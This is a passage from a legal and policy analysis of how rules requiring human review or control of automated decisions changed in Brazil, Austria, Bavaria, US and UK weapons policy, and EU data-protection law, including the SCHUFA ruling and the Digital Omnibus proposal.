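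The requirement for human review was therefore gone before the law took effect in September 2020, and no rejected applicant ever had a chance to use it. Even so, its removal from the text Congress enacted in 2018 is one of the clearest weakenings of the period. Article 20 still does not specify who or what must carry out the review, so a bank can answer a complaint about its software by running the case through other software. Applicants can ask for the criteria behind the decision, but if a company withholds them as trade secrets, the authority may audit its system for discrimination. In December 2024 the Senate passed an AI bill that would give people affected by high-risk systems a right to human review, and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies.

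### How much each change left to people

| Text | Can a machine decide matters that call for judgment? | What the text still requires of people |
|---|---|---|
| Vienna Convention, Article 34 bis | Yes, all real-time driving decisions | Nothing, unless national law adds a duty |
| German section 35a | No | Consider relevant facts that the program would miss |
| French law of 2018 | Yes, within rules that the authority controls and can explain | Control the algorithm and take part in deciding appeals |
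| Australian deeming provisions | Yes, if the arrangement covers them | Keep the program under the office-holder's control |
| Brazilian Article 20 | Yes | Nothing specific, since software may do the review |

All these changes were more public than a lenient reading of "solely", which a bank can adopt privately. Its customers may then need years of litigation to challenge that reading, as the Uber drivers did. When a government proposes new wording, its opponents know what to oppose and when. French legislators used that opportunity to add conditions, and Brazil's Congress at least voted on the veto.

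However, an open procedure does not guarantee a protective result, and deeming provisions are visible only to someone who reads the whole text. Someone who reads only as far as Article 8 of the Vienna Convention, for example, would conclude that every car needs a driver.

The German limit is the easiest to justify. When the law dictates the result, an official mainly checks the facts, and the duty to consider what the program missed partly replaces that check. Automating a decision where the law leaves a choice also removes the person who was supposed to make that choice.

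### Austria and Bavaria in 2026

Two neighbouring legislatures have since gone further than section 35a. In Austria, section 18(3) of the general procedure act required a person to approve every administrative decision. On 23 September 2026 the lower house passed a new section 18a that lets authorities issue written decisions fully automatically, using fixed rules or AI. Cornelißen (2026) reported in *Österreich erlaubt Bescheide ohne Menschen* that the three governing parties voted for it, the Freedom Party and the Greens voted against it, and the upper house's consent was considered a formality.

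The state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Pröll, gave fee notices and general subsidies as examples. The same bill also lets authorities pay some benefits without an application, according to APA-OTS's *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026), a parliamentary press release. The explanatory notes published by Parlament Österreich also list automated decisions in administrative penalty cases, where the loss of a person's approval matters more than it does when a computer pays people money they are owed.

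Bavaria, which has its own procedure act for state authorities, dropped the limit on discretion. In late 2026 its parliament voted to let AI make discretionary decisions, in principle in every kind of administrative procedure, according to the Bayerische Staatszeitung. Florian Herrmann, the minister in charge of the state chancellery, said grants, public procurement, market permits and simple building permits would be sensible places to start.

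Johannes Becher of the Greens called the law a "blank cheque" for AI and wanted people to decide wherever experience and tact matter. Horst Arnold of the Social Democrats predicted a flood of lawsuits that would merely move the bureaucracy into the courts. Herrmann replied that AI would base decisions on broader knowledge, and that courts also overturn decisions made by officials.

Herrmann may be right about accuracy, but legislatures also grant discretion because they cannot foresee every case. An official can depart from normal practice when an applicant's situation is unusual, and can be asked to justify it. If software weighs the same factors the same way for every building permit, the authority has in effect replaced its discretion with a fixed rule that parliament never wrote. Applicants can still challenge the result in court.

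## The dispute over human control and human judgment in weapons policy, 2013 to 2023

The US directive of November 2012 required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Within five months, a British campaign group proposed a stricter standard, "meaningful human control". Governments argued over the two phrases at the United Nations in Geneva for the next decade. The dispute was mainly about timing. Campaigners wanted a person to consider and start each attack, while the United States accepted that people might make most of their judgments earlier, when they designed, approved or deployed a weapon.

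### The origin of "meaningful human control"

On 26 March 2013 a British defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Article 36, a British organisation that works to prevent harm from weapons, started from this promise in its paper *Killer Robots* (2013) and compared it with a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note. The note described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. The ministry thought that letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step", and would be "entirely legal" if the system properly assessed the principles of the law of war.

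The minister and the ministry did not strictly contradict each other, because the note described what the law allowed and warned that such a system would be expensive and hard to build. But Article 36 saw that "human control" alone could mean very little. A person always sets some limits on a weapon's mission, even if only by choosing where to launch it, so a government could claim human control over almost any weapon. The group therefore asked states to accept a legal duty to keep every individual attack under *meaningful* human control.

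This would require the operator and the planners to have enough information about the target area, why a particular target was suggested, the aims of the mission and the likely effects of the attack. The operator would have to start the attack by a positive action. Everyone who assessed the information or carried out the attack would be accountable for the result.

Article 36 accepted that some existing weapons, such as ships' missile defences and artillery shells with sensors, attack whatever their sensors recognise. Governments defended these weapons by arguing that the operator understands what the sensor responds to and controls where, or for how long, it is active. The group wanted governments to define both limits, since a sensor that is reliable at sea may not be reliable in a city. In its view, one attack could include several targets, but control would no longer be meaningful if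 the weapon carried out a series of attacks that each required a new assessment of the target and its surroundings.

A missile-defence crew that sees rockets coming and switches on the automatic mode takes a positive action, and the salvo is arguably a single engagement, so the battery could meet this standard even though nobody approves each shot. Leaving the battery on for a month while civilian aircraft passed through the area would be harder to defend. A drone that spent a day looking for enemy fighters and attacking them in different places would not meet the standard, because each attack would need its own assessment.

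Article 36 (2013) asked diplomats in Geneva that November what constitutes meaningful human control "over individual attacks". People soon dropped the last three words, as UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noted, so the phrase could also refer to control over a whole weapon system or its critical functions. The difference is large, because a government can control a weapon system by choosing its software without anyone considering a particular attack.

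Campaigners also used the phrase "meaningful human control" to specify what they wanted to ban. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) defined fully autonomous weapons as those that would select and engage targets without it. In a paper for an expert group, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) treated the phrase as a placeholder that still needed a definition. They wanted human control to help hold people accountable and to ensure that a moral agent makes decisions affecting people's lives, bodies and property. In their view, this required states to settle how to train operators and design weapons so that human involvement was of good quality, and which powers to reserve for human operators. Amoroso and Tamburrini considered the second question more important, and noted that scholars, states and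 campaigners had already made many attempts to answer it.

### Why the United States preferred "judgment"

The United States set out its position most fully in *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies*, a working paper it submitted in Geneva in August 2018. The paper describes "appropriate" as a flexible term because no "fixed, one-size-fits-all level" of human judgment suits every context. The right level could differ between weapons, between kinds of warfare, and even between functions of the same weapon.

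Part of the argument was that insisting on direct control can make a person less likely to get the intended result. Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot can hit incoming projectiles much faster and more accurately than a gunner could by hand. Hellfire and Javelin missiles steer themselves towards a target that a person has identified. The paper also cites an Air Force system that takes control of an aircraft about to hit the ground and returns it to the pilot once the danger has passed.

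The United States also argued that control and judgment are different. An operator might control every part of a weapon but would exercise "little, if any, judgment" if they pressed a button by reflex whenever the weapon recommended a strike. But if software took over the routine tasks, the operator might have more time to understand the wider situation.

This describes automation bias well, but it is a weak argument against meaningful human control. Article 36 (2015) had already written that control must be more than "a person pressing a button when instructed by a computer", so both sides rejected that kind of approval. The American paper mostly argued against manual control of the weapon, which Article 36 had not demanded.

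The two sides differed more over how much one human decision can cover. The American paper describes an autonomous weapon that can operate only inside an enemy headquarters complex, and compares its use to firing artillery at an area. The commander decides that the complex is a lawful target, and the weapon then finds its own targets within it. Article 36 might accept this as one attack if it ended quickly. The United States set no such time limit in principle, and said its directive reflected "a deliberate decision to permit weapons" that make targeting decisions.

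On accountability, the paper argued that people remain responsible for using force whatever weapon they choose, because machines are not moral agents that come between a commander and the result. It also warned that new international standards might soon be obsolete, and stated that control is "not, and should not be, an end in itself".

### Whether the American standard forbids anything

Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither version of the US directive makes clear what an appropriate level of judgment is or who determines it. Without a minimum, the Defense Department could call even a very low level appropriate. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the policy, said that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role*.

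The American paper gives this objection some support. It predicts that, as engineers improve autonomous functions, "more situations will likely arise" in which those functions are more appropriate than manual control. The standard can therefore require less and less of people without anyone amending it. Some of that change would be a response to better weapons, which a flexible standard is meant to allow. But if officials accepted less human judgment for the same weapon on the same mission, they would be weakening the rule, and the public would see no change in its text.

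The standard does set some limit. An official who took it seriously could hardly approve a weapon whose operator confirmed strikes on buildings by reflex, given what the United States wrote about such operators. But nobody outside the department can tell whether officials have ever refused a weapon on this ground. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. When campaigners asked again in January 2023, an official declined to comment on individual systems.

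The case for flexibility is also much stronger for some weapons than for others. An incoming rocket is easy to recognise, and the crew has seconds to react. A person in a street may be a fighter, a civilian or someone trying to surrender, and a sensor is much less likely to tell which. States could set a minimum level of human control for attacks on people without disabling their missile defences. By 2023 Human Rights Watch was proposing a similar approach, with a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a duty to keep meaningful human control over the others.

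### What states agreed in Geneva

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. States began with informal meetings in 2014 and set up a group of governmental experts in 2016. The group works by consensus, so any state can block a result. At its April 2018 session, delegations variously spoke of human control, supervision, oversight and judgment.

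The experts avoided choosing between these terms. They first drew up ten "possible" guiding principles. In 2019, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, they recommended dropping the word "possible" and adding an eleventh principle, on human-machine interaction. The treaty's member states endorsed the list that year, including the principle that humans must remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons.

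Responsibility is a weaker requirement than control. A commander can be responsible for sending out a weapon that later attacks something no person has looked at. The United States had argued this a year earlier, so it could endorse the principle without changing its policy. Campaigners could still object that a commander who can't foresee what a weapon will attack is poorly placed to take responsibility for the attack. The principles are not binding and do not state when a person has to be involved, but they did not weaken an existing requirement, because the talks had not produced a stricter one.

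Later proposals did not settle the dispute. In 2021 the United States suggested a voluntary code of conduct, which won little support. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note in the American Journal of International Law, describes the experts' session of May 2023. The United States and six other countries, including Britain, proposed draft articles based on existing law. The group adopted non-binding conclusions instead of these articles or the rival proposals.

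By July 2023 a clear majority of states wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons. That month the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked states to conclude one by 2026 that would ban lethal autonomous weapons that "function without human control or oversight" and cannot comply with the law of war. The words "or oversight" make this standard weaker than the one proposed by the advocacy group Article 36, since a weapon might fall outside the ban if someone merely watched it.

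### Britain's move from control to involvement

Earlier in the month that Britain made its 2013 promise, Lord Astor had written that no planned offensive system would be able to attack "without involving a human in the command decision-making process". In 2016, Article 36's *The United Kingdom and lethal autonomous weapons systems* still treated permanent human control as British policy and asked the government to explain how that control worked for existing weapons.

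In its 2022 policy on military AI, the Ministry of Defence instead called for human involvement appropriate to the context. Like the American standard, this leaves the level of involvement open. It also differs from the old promise because someone can be involved in an attack without being able to direct or stop it. And where Lord Astor had said "always", the new wording lets the level of involvement vary, so what is appropriate in one context may be too little in another.

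The 2022 formula weakened the 2013 promise to the public for a drone that searches an area and attacks anyone who matches its description of an enemy fighter. The promise required a person to control the drone's operation. Under the formula, the ministry could decide that a commander was sufficiently involved by having chosen the area and description earlier.

The legal effect was smaller, because a minister's statement in Parliament does not bind the armed forces as a statute would, and the 2011 doctrine had already cast doubt on the statement. The new wording may also describe missile defences more accurately than a promise of constant control. But Britain still used the stronger language in the same year, when it joined France and the United States in promising to "maintain human control and involvement" over critical actions relating to nuclear weapons (SIPRI 2025).

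### The 2012 and 2023 directives compared

Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks approved a new version of Directive 3000.09 on 25 January 2023, expanding it from 15 pages to 24. The central requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" stayed the same. The Department of Defense presented the new version as a clarification, but it changed the substance of the exemptions from senior review.

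| Clause | 2012 | 2023 | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who operates the weapon | A "human operator" | An "operator", defined as a person | Unchanged |
| Groups of targets an operator may select for a semi-autonomous weapon | Not defined | A particular group, such as one formation of tanks, and not a type of target | Stricter or clearer |
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other constraints | Stricter |
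| Armed drone with a semi-autonomous weapon that loses contact | Must not select new targets | No separate rule | Slightly weaker |
| Supervised defences exempt from senior review | Local defence of crewed bases and onboard defence of crewed vehicles | Also networked defence from elsewhere, and defence of uncrewed vehicles | Weaker |
| Changed versions of an approved weapon | No specific rule | New review if the changes are substantial | Stricter |
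| Purpose of testing | To "ensure" that weapons work as intended | To provide "sufficient confidence" that they do | Weaker wording |

The removal of "human" before "operator" is less alarming than it looks, because the new glossary defines an operator as a person, as Human Rights Watch pointed out. The Department of Defense had already used almost the same definition in 2012. The change from "shall" to "will" also seems harmless, since the department's style guide tells its writers not to use "shall".

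Human Rights Watch was more concerned about the loss of several references to "control", a word that American diplomats had repeatedly opposed in Geneva. A Pentagon official said the department had removed the word "for technical accuracy" and because it had raised questions about how control differed from judgment. The deletion that Human Rights Watch quotes concerned a weapon falling under the control of "unauthorized parties", such as hackers. The new text still requires protection against them but calls the danger interference. It also keeps operator control over the choice of targets for semi-autonomous weapons. The edits fit the American position in the talks but reduced the operator's duties only slightly.

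In 2023 the Department of Defense weakened its requirement for senior review of autonomous weapons. Under the 2012 policy, a supervised autonomous defence was exempt only if it protected a crewed base, ship or vehicle. The 2023 policy also exempts supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, provided that they attack equipment. Unlike the exemption for crewed sites, this one does not require a sudden or massed attack. An automatic gun defending an uncrewed Navy supply ship, for example, needed senior review under the 2012 policy but does not under the 2023 policy if it attacks equipment and an operator can stop it.

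How much the directive was softened depends on what "defending" means. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy researcher, told Breaking Defense that the word "is doing a ton of work". A supply robot could carry an autonomous cannon to protect itself, stray near enemy tanks and open fire on them. Under the directive, the tanks would count as equipment, although they usually have people inside.

The exemption for missile defences also grew. A battery that protects a base no longer has to stand near it, and can be part of a network. Such a weapon must still be operator-supervised, which casts doubt on Breaking Defense's conclusion that it may keep firing if the network fails and no supervisor can see what is happening. Designers would have to explain how an operator could stop it over a broken connection. The change did not affect batteries whose crews sit beside them on the base.

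**Drones that lose contact.** The 2023 text drops the rule that a drone with semi-autonomous weapons must not choose new targets if it loses communications. It exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review, but not if the system also has an autonomous mode, so a drone designed to start choosing targets when its link fails would normally need that review. The department therefore replaced a specific design rule with a decision by senior officials. This weakens the protection for the human role but does not remove it.

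The 2023 definition of a "specific target group" made the policy stricter for weapons that select targets by category. Under the 2012 text, a missile sent to destroy any tank in a valley was arguably semi-autonomous. The 2023 glossary rules out that reading because even a particular model of tank does not count as a specific target group. A missile that finds its own tanks is therefore autonomous and needs senior review unless an exemption applies.

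Three officials must still approve a weapon at each of the two review stages. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff now takes part instead of the chairman, and the research and acquisition chiefs each take part in one stage. The officials must check more than before, including the risk to people and objects that are not targets and whether engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon. The department must also document why a weapon is exempt from review.

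The deputy secretary can still waive the review in urgent cases. The waiver clause no longer expressly exempts the legal review from waiver, but this probably makes little difference, because another part of the directive requires the military services to carry out legal reviews.

A new working group of officials from across the department advises on whether a weapon needs senior review. Horowitz said the group helps to "put the paper package together", while the senior officials still decide. Paul Scharre, who had led the drafting of the first directive, told Breaking Defense that developers previously did not know whom to approach or how to start a review. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought the clearer procedure was meant to give project managers a green light. A clear procedure makes approval easier, but it also makes the review harder for a service to ignore.

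The department also wrote its five ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, into the directive. AI in weapons must be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Governability matters most for the human role because it calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, but it does not require that a person do so.

### The nuclear clause in the Political Declaration

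On 16 February 2023, three weeks after the new directive, the State Department tried to spread American principles abroad by presenting a declaration on the military use of AI at a summit in The Hague. The Inside Unmanned Systems article *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* reproduces the declaration's twelve non-binding guidelines. Under one, states should "maintain human control and involvement" for all actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons. Under another, they should exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" in developing, deploying and using military AI. The United States thus accepted the word "control" for nuclear weapons while resisting it for autonomous weapons in general.

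No other country publicly endorsed this version. A representative of Stop Killer Robots called it "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years", because the campaign saw it as an attempt to undermine a treaty. The United States then negotiated a new text, and 32 states had endorsed it by 1 November 2023.

None of the ten measures in the final *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* mentions nuclear weapons. Depp (2024), a researcher at the think tank CNAS and an outside observer, writes in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* that many signatories did not want to legitimise nuclear weapons by agreeing to limits on them. This is plausible, since a state that wants to abolish nuclear weapons may object to a text about the proper way to decide on using them. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible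 Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, comment on the final text paragraph by paragraph but do not discuss the absence of a clause on nuclear weapons, although Steene was a Pentagon adviser who had helped develop the declaration.

The negotiators also removed the general standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment". Under the final text, staff should exercise "appropriate care", and states should train them to make "context-informed judgments" and to guard against automation bias, which the February draft had not mentioned. Neither omission lowered a duty that any state already had, because the February draft was a proposal. The United States remained committed to human control over nuclear decisions through its own 2022 nuclear policy and its statement with Britain and France.

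Depp wanted the United States to pursue the nuclear clause elsewhere, starting with the other permanent members of the UN Security Council. Similar wording appeared again in September 2024 in the "Blueprint for Action", a non-binding text from a Seoul summit on military AI. Fortune (2024) reported that China took part in the summit but did not sign the text.

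## The EU Court's wider reading of Article 22 and the attempt to rewrite it, 2023 to 2026

Until 2023, European authorities usually looked for an automated decision at the end of a process, when a bank or an employer gave its answer. In December of that year, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled that a credit agency had already made one when it calculated a score. The ruling brought many more loan refusals under Article 22 of the GDPR. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording the article so that companies could leave more of these decisions to software. The proposal was still under negotiation in December 2026.

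### The SCHUFA judgment

A German bank refused a loan to a woman whom the court papers call OQ, relying on a score from SCHUFA, the credit agency that had won the 2014 case about its secret formula. According to *SCHUFA case*, a summary by the law firm TLT, OQ asked SCHUFA to erase data it held about her and to explain how it had assessed her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse took no action against SCHUFA, so OQ sued the state in the administrative court in Wiesbaden.

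The Wiesbaden court referred the case to the CJEU in October 2021. *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, by the barristers' chambers Cloisters, explains that the court asked whether calculating the probability that someone will repay a loan counts as an automated decision if the agency passes the figure to another organisation that "draws strongly" on it.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU answered yes. It read "decision" broadly, to cover acts that can affect a person in many ways, and held that calculating a score can be such an act. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's software produced the score without human help. To decide whether the score affected OQ seriously enough, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a bank refuses the loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low. Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out that the ruling therefore depends on a factual finding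 about how banks behave.

The Court also reasoned, on practical grounds, that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would create "a lacuna in legal protection", as quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. The agency would not have to explain the score to the applicant, and the bank usually could not. This had been the position in Germany since 2014.

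As the law firm Bristows notes in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the Court also confirmed that Article 22(1) is a prohibition in principle, whether or not anyone invokes it.

### What changed for the loan applicant

In the loan case, the German ruling of 2014 treated the agency's score only as preparation if a human made the final decision. Since December 2023, the score itself has counted as a solely automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. A clerk's signature on the refusal does not change this, because the agency made its decision before the file reached the clerk.

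The agency therefore needs one of the exceptions in Article 22. It has no contract with the applicant, but the contract exception refers to a contract with "a data controller", so it might cover the applicant's planned contract with the bank. Explicit consent is possible, but a person who needs a loan can hardly refuse it. Germany had a statute on credit scores, but the Wiesbaden court doubted that it was a valid authorisation under EU law, and the CJEU left the question to that court.

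By the fixed-case test, the rule became stricter in Germany. The same applicant, with the same score and the same inattentive clerk, gained protection at a stage where German courts had recognised none. The bank's own duties changed less, because a refusal was already solely automated under the regulators' 2018 guidelines if the clerk had no influence on the result.

The human intervention that follows from the judgment may still disappoint the applicant. An employee of the agency can correct a wrong entry and recalculate the score but cannot grant the loan, so the applicant would have to return to the bank and hope the new score changes the bank's decision. A review by someone at the bank who has the whole file and the power to approve the loan would help the applicant more.

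### How strongly, and who has to prove it

The judgment's only measure of strong reliance is "almost all cases", which describes the facts of one dispute. A bank that refuses 98 of every 100 low-scoring applicants presumably draws strongly on the score, but it is hard to say the same of a bank that refuses 60.

Refusal rates are also imperfect evidence of how much the score matters. People with low scores often have low incomes or existing debts, so a careful clerk who had never seen the score might refuse most of them anyway. A court would have to compare applicants with similar finances but different scores, or look at cases in which the clerk and the score disagreed. Both methods require the bank's files, which the applicant does not have.

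A score's effect can also differ between applicants. Many banks treat a low score as a reason to refuse an applicant, but they do not approve one on a high score alone because they also look at income and collateral. The score may therefore have decided the outcome for a rejected applicant with a low score, but it probably did not for one with a high score who was rejected for lack of income.

Proof is harder still because three parties are involved. The credit agency may not know what each customer does with its scores, and the bank may not be a party to the lawsuit. In OQ's case the Wiesbaden court had already described how banks behaved, so the CJEU did not have to decide who must prove it. The GDPR requires organisations to demonstrate that they comply with its principles, and the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had required Uber to show that its human review was real. Both support placing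 the burden of proof on the company. But a credit agency would have to produce evidence about another company's employees, whereas Uber was describing its own.

An agency could respond by treating every score as a decision, which is the safest and most expensive course. It could also make its customers promise not to rely too heavily on the score. This might improve lending if the agency checked that customers kept the promise, but the promise would be a mere formality if nobody checked.

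### The Austrian employment service

Two weeks later, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the new reading to a public authority, the national employment service (AMS). The AMS had developed software that used data such as age, sex, education and employment history to estimate job-seekers' chances of finding work. The software sorted them into high, medium and low groups, which were meant to influence how much support they received. Counsellors could depart from the result.

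The data protection authority prohibited the system in August 2020. The Federal Administrative Court lifted the prohibition that December, partly because the final decision lay with the counsellors. On 21 December 2023 the Supreme Administrative Court set this judgment aside and sent the case back to the lower court. Following the SCHUFA ruling, the higher court held that the calculation would itself be an automated decision if it decisively guided what the counsellors did.

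The AMS case extends the SCHUFA reasoning to scores produced and used within one organisation. SCHUFA and the bank were separate, and the Court had worried that neither would have to explain the score. The AMS ran the software and employed the counsellors, so it could have explained both steps. The Austrian court still looked at the calculation's influence on the counsellors' decisions. On that approach, a bank could not avoid the SCHUFA judgment simply by producing its scores in-house.

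Written instructions to question the software's result are relevant evidence, but they cannot establish whether the result guides counsellors' decisions. A counsellor with a long queue may find it easier to accept the suggested group than to justify another one.

### Explanations after Dun & Bradstreet

In February 2025 the CJEU ruled on how much a company must reveal about an automated decision. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, using an automated assessment, had rated her as not creditworthy enough. She asked the agency for the "meaningful information about the logic involved" to which the GDPR entitles people subject to such decisions.

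The Court held that the agency had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data to reach the result. It could not meet this duty with a complex formula, because she would not understand it, but it did not have to describe every step of the calculation either. It might be acceptable to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. In the loan case, the agency could explain that two unpaid phone bills lowered the applicant's score, and that the score would have been high enough without them.

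The Court also limited trade secrecy. A company that considers the information secret must submit it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. National law may not rule out disclosure as a general rule when a trade secret is at stake, as an Austrian provision did. Germany's 2014 SCHUFA ruling had required no such case-by-case weighing.

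An explanation makes the right to human review easier to use, though it does not itself add a person to the decision. An applicant who knows that the phone bills mattered can show a reviewer that someone else ran them up. The Amsterdam appeal court granted detailed explanations only for solely automated decisions. Where courts take that approach, the SCHUFA judgment helps applicants more, because it treats more scores as solely automated decisions.

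### The Commission's proposal of November 2025

The Commission published its Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The package would amend several digital laws, including the GDPR. It would give Article 22 a new opening and add to the article's contract exception. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft from June, includes both proposals and later changes by national governments.

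The current article sets out a right with three exceptions. The Commission's version says that a decision with legal or similarly significant effects "may be based solely on automated processing" only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Britain's 2025 reform had also replaced a restriction with a conditional permission.

The rewrite changes a right into a permission but keeps the same three permitted cases. The words "only where" confirm the CJEU's reading of Article 22 as a prohibition, because they prevent a company from arguing that it may automate freely until somebody objects. The new opening words could still matter in doubtful cases. Courts usually interpret exceptions to a right narrowly, and a company could argue that the conditions of a permission should be read more broadly.

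The addition to the contract exception would have a more direct effect. The Commission wanted a decision to count as necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". A bank could then rely on the exception even if it had a clerk who could decide just as well.

Suppose a small bank receives ten loan applications a day and employs a clerk with time to read them. The clerk's availability makes the contract exception hard to claim under the 2018 guidelines. Under the Commission's wording, that availability would no longer count against the bank, which could refuse all ten applicants by software and ask the clerk to look only at the files of those who complained.

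This would weaken the requirement for a human decision, because the applicant would lose protection against an automated refusal but keep the right to a review afterwards. It would also affect other contracts that begin with an application, such as insurance and employment contracts. Even an employer with twenty applicants could argue that it needed software to produce a shortlist.

Under one limit, set in a recital, a company with several equally effective automated methods should choose the least intrusive. The recital does not require the company to consider whether a person should decide instead.

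The Commission also proposed limiting the right of access, which people use to find out about automated decisions. The change would have let a company refuse a request if the person "abuses" the right for purposes "other than the protection of their data". OQ and the Uber drivers wanted information partly to challenge a refused loan or a dismissal. A company might have argued that this was not a data protection purpose, although it would still have had to show abuse.

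### The case for the proposal and the objections

The Commission's main argument for changing Article 22 was legal certainty. A bank cannot easily tell in advance whether a regulator will consider automation necessary, because that depends on the volume of applications, what alternatives exist and how well each works. The strict test also, oddly, puts a lender that employs clerks in a weaker position than one that has dismissed them all, because the clerks are an obvious alternative to software.

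The wording of the current article gives the Commission some support too. It requires the *decision* to be necessary for the contract, and a bank cannot make a loan without deciding whether to lend. The regulators' guidelines instead require that *automating* the decision be necessary. But on the Commission's reading the condition would exclude very little, because almost every contract requires somebody to decide whether to enter into it. In a 2023 case about Meta, the CJEU had interpreted a neighbouring provision on contracts strictly, requiring processing to be objectively indispensable to the contract. That ruling makes it harder to present the Commission's wording as a clarification of existing law.

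According to the June mandate, the Commission said the proposal was not intended to weaken protections and would keep the same standards for fundamental rights. The text does not support this claim for the small bank's applicants. The Commission could have addressed the uncertainty differently, for example by setting a number of applications above which a company may treat human review as impractical.

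In *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights organisations, treated the "architecture of Article 22" as a core structural element of the GDPR. It welcomed national governments' apparent removal of the Commission's changes from the first draft. In *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), EDRi still called on legislators to reject the whole package, arguing that some of the remaining amendments could weaken safeguards in practice.

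Business groups wanted the reform to go ahead. In *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish employers' confederation, complained about the reform in general, saying that the governments were retreating from simplifying the GDPR and that the package had taken a step in entirely the wrong direction. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a pro-reform commentary, doubted that new exemptions would help much, because it expected the same authorities to interpret them as narrowly as they had the rest of the GDPR.

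On 11 February 2026, the European Data Protection Supervisor and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, adopted a joint opinion on the package. National governments took the opinion into account when they revised the text that spring.

### What the governments kept

The Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate laws, discussed five compromise texts between January and June 2026, all drafted by Cyprus, which held the presidency. The first was the Council's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dated 20 February. EDRi thought this text no longer contained the changes to Article 22.

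The Council of the EU's *Explanatory note accompanying the Presidency compromise text* (April 2026), written by the presidency, explains that several governments wanted to keep Article 22 as a prohibition with limited exemptions, and that the new draft did so. But the note also endorses a recital under which a decision by software can be necessary for a contract even if it could also be made another way. The presidency described this as a clarification that would make the contract exception easier to apply.

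The presidency presented another revision on 27 May, as Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reported. The June draft kept the recital, which now stated outright that a company may automate a decision that a human could also take.

| Point | GDPR, 2016 | Commission, November 2025 | Council draft, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening of Article 22 | Right not to be subject to solely automated decisions | Such decisions allowed only under conditions | Right restored |
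| Contract exception when a clerk could decide | Article silent; regulators apply a strict test | Available | Available, according to the recital |
| Human intervention on request after a contract-based decision | Required | Required | Required |
| Refusing an access request as abusive | Only if "manifestly unfounded or excessive" | Also for purposes unrelated to data protection | If the company demonstrates an abusive intention |

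The governments kept the more important change, at least in the preamble, while reversing the more visible one. A recital cannot override the article it explains, but it can influence the reading of a word the article leaves undefined, such as "necessary". A bank could cite the new recital to defend automated refusals, much as the regulators had relied on recital 71 to read Article 22 as a prohibition.

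EU governments agreed on a negotiating position on 21 October 2026, under the Irish presidency (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). This was four months after the June draft, so the agreed wording on Article 22 may differ from the draft's. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position. The German government's reported objections concerned cookies and the lack of an impact assessment, so its vote is not evidence that it wanted a stricter rule on automated decisions.

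Parliament was further behind. Stroebele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that its political camps were still far apart in early October. For its *Ranking* of members of Parliament, the privacy organisation noyb analysed more than 1,000 amendments to the package's GDPR and online privacy provisions. Rijo (2026) noted in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* on 25 October that Parliament still had no position. Rudl expected one in February.

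Heads of government had asked in March 2026 for agreement on all such packages by the end of the year. On Parliament's timetable, talks between the two institutions cannot begin before early 2027. Until they agree on a text, the 2016 wording of Article 22 remains in force, along with the CJEU's broad reading of "decision".

### Human oversight in the AI Act

The AI Act, an EU regulation adopted in 2024, bases its main duties on what a system is for and how risky that use is, not on whether software decides alone. It lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, so a bank that uses a system for this is still covered by the Act if it adds a human reviewer.

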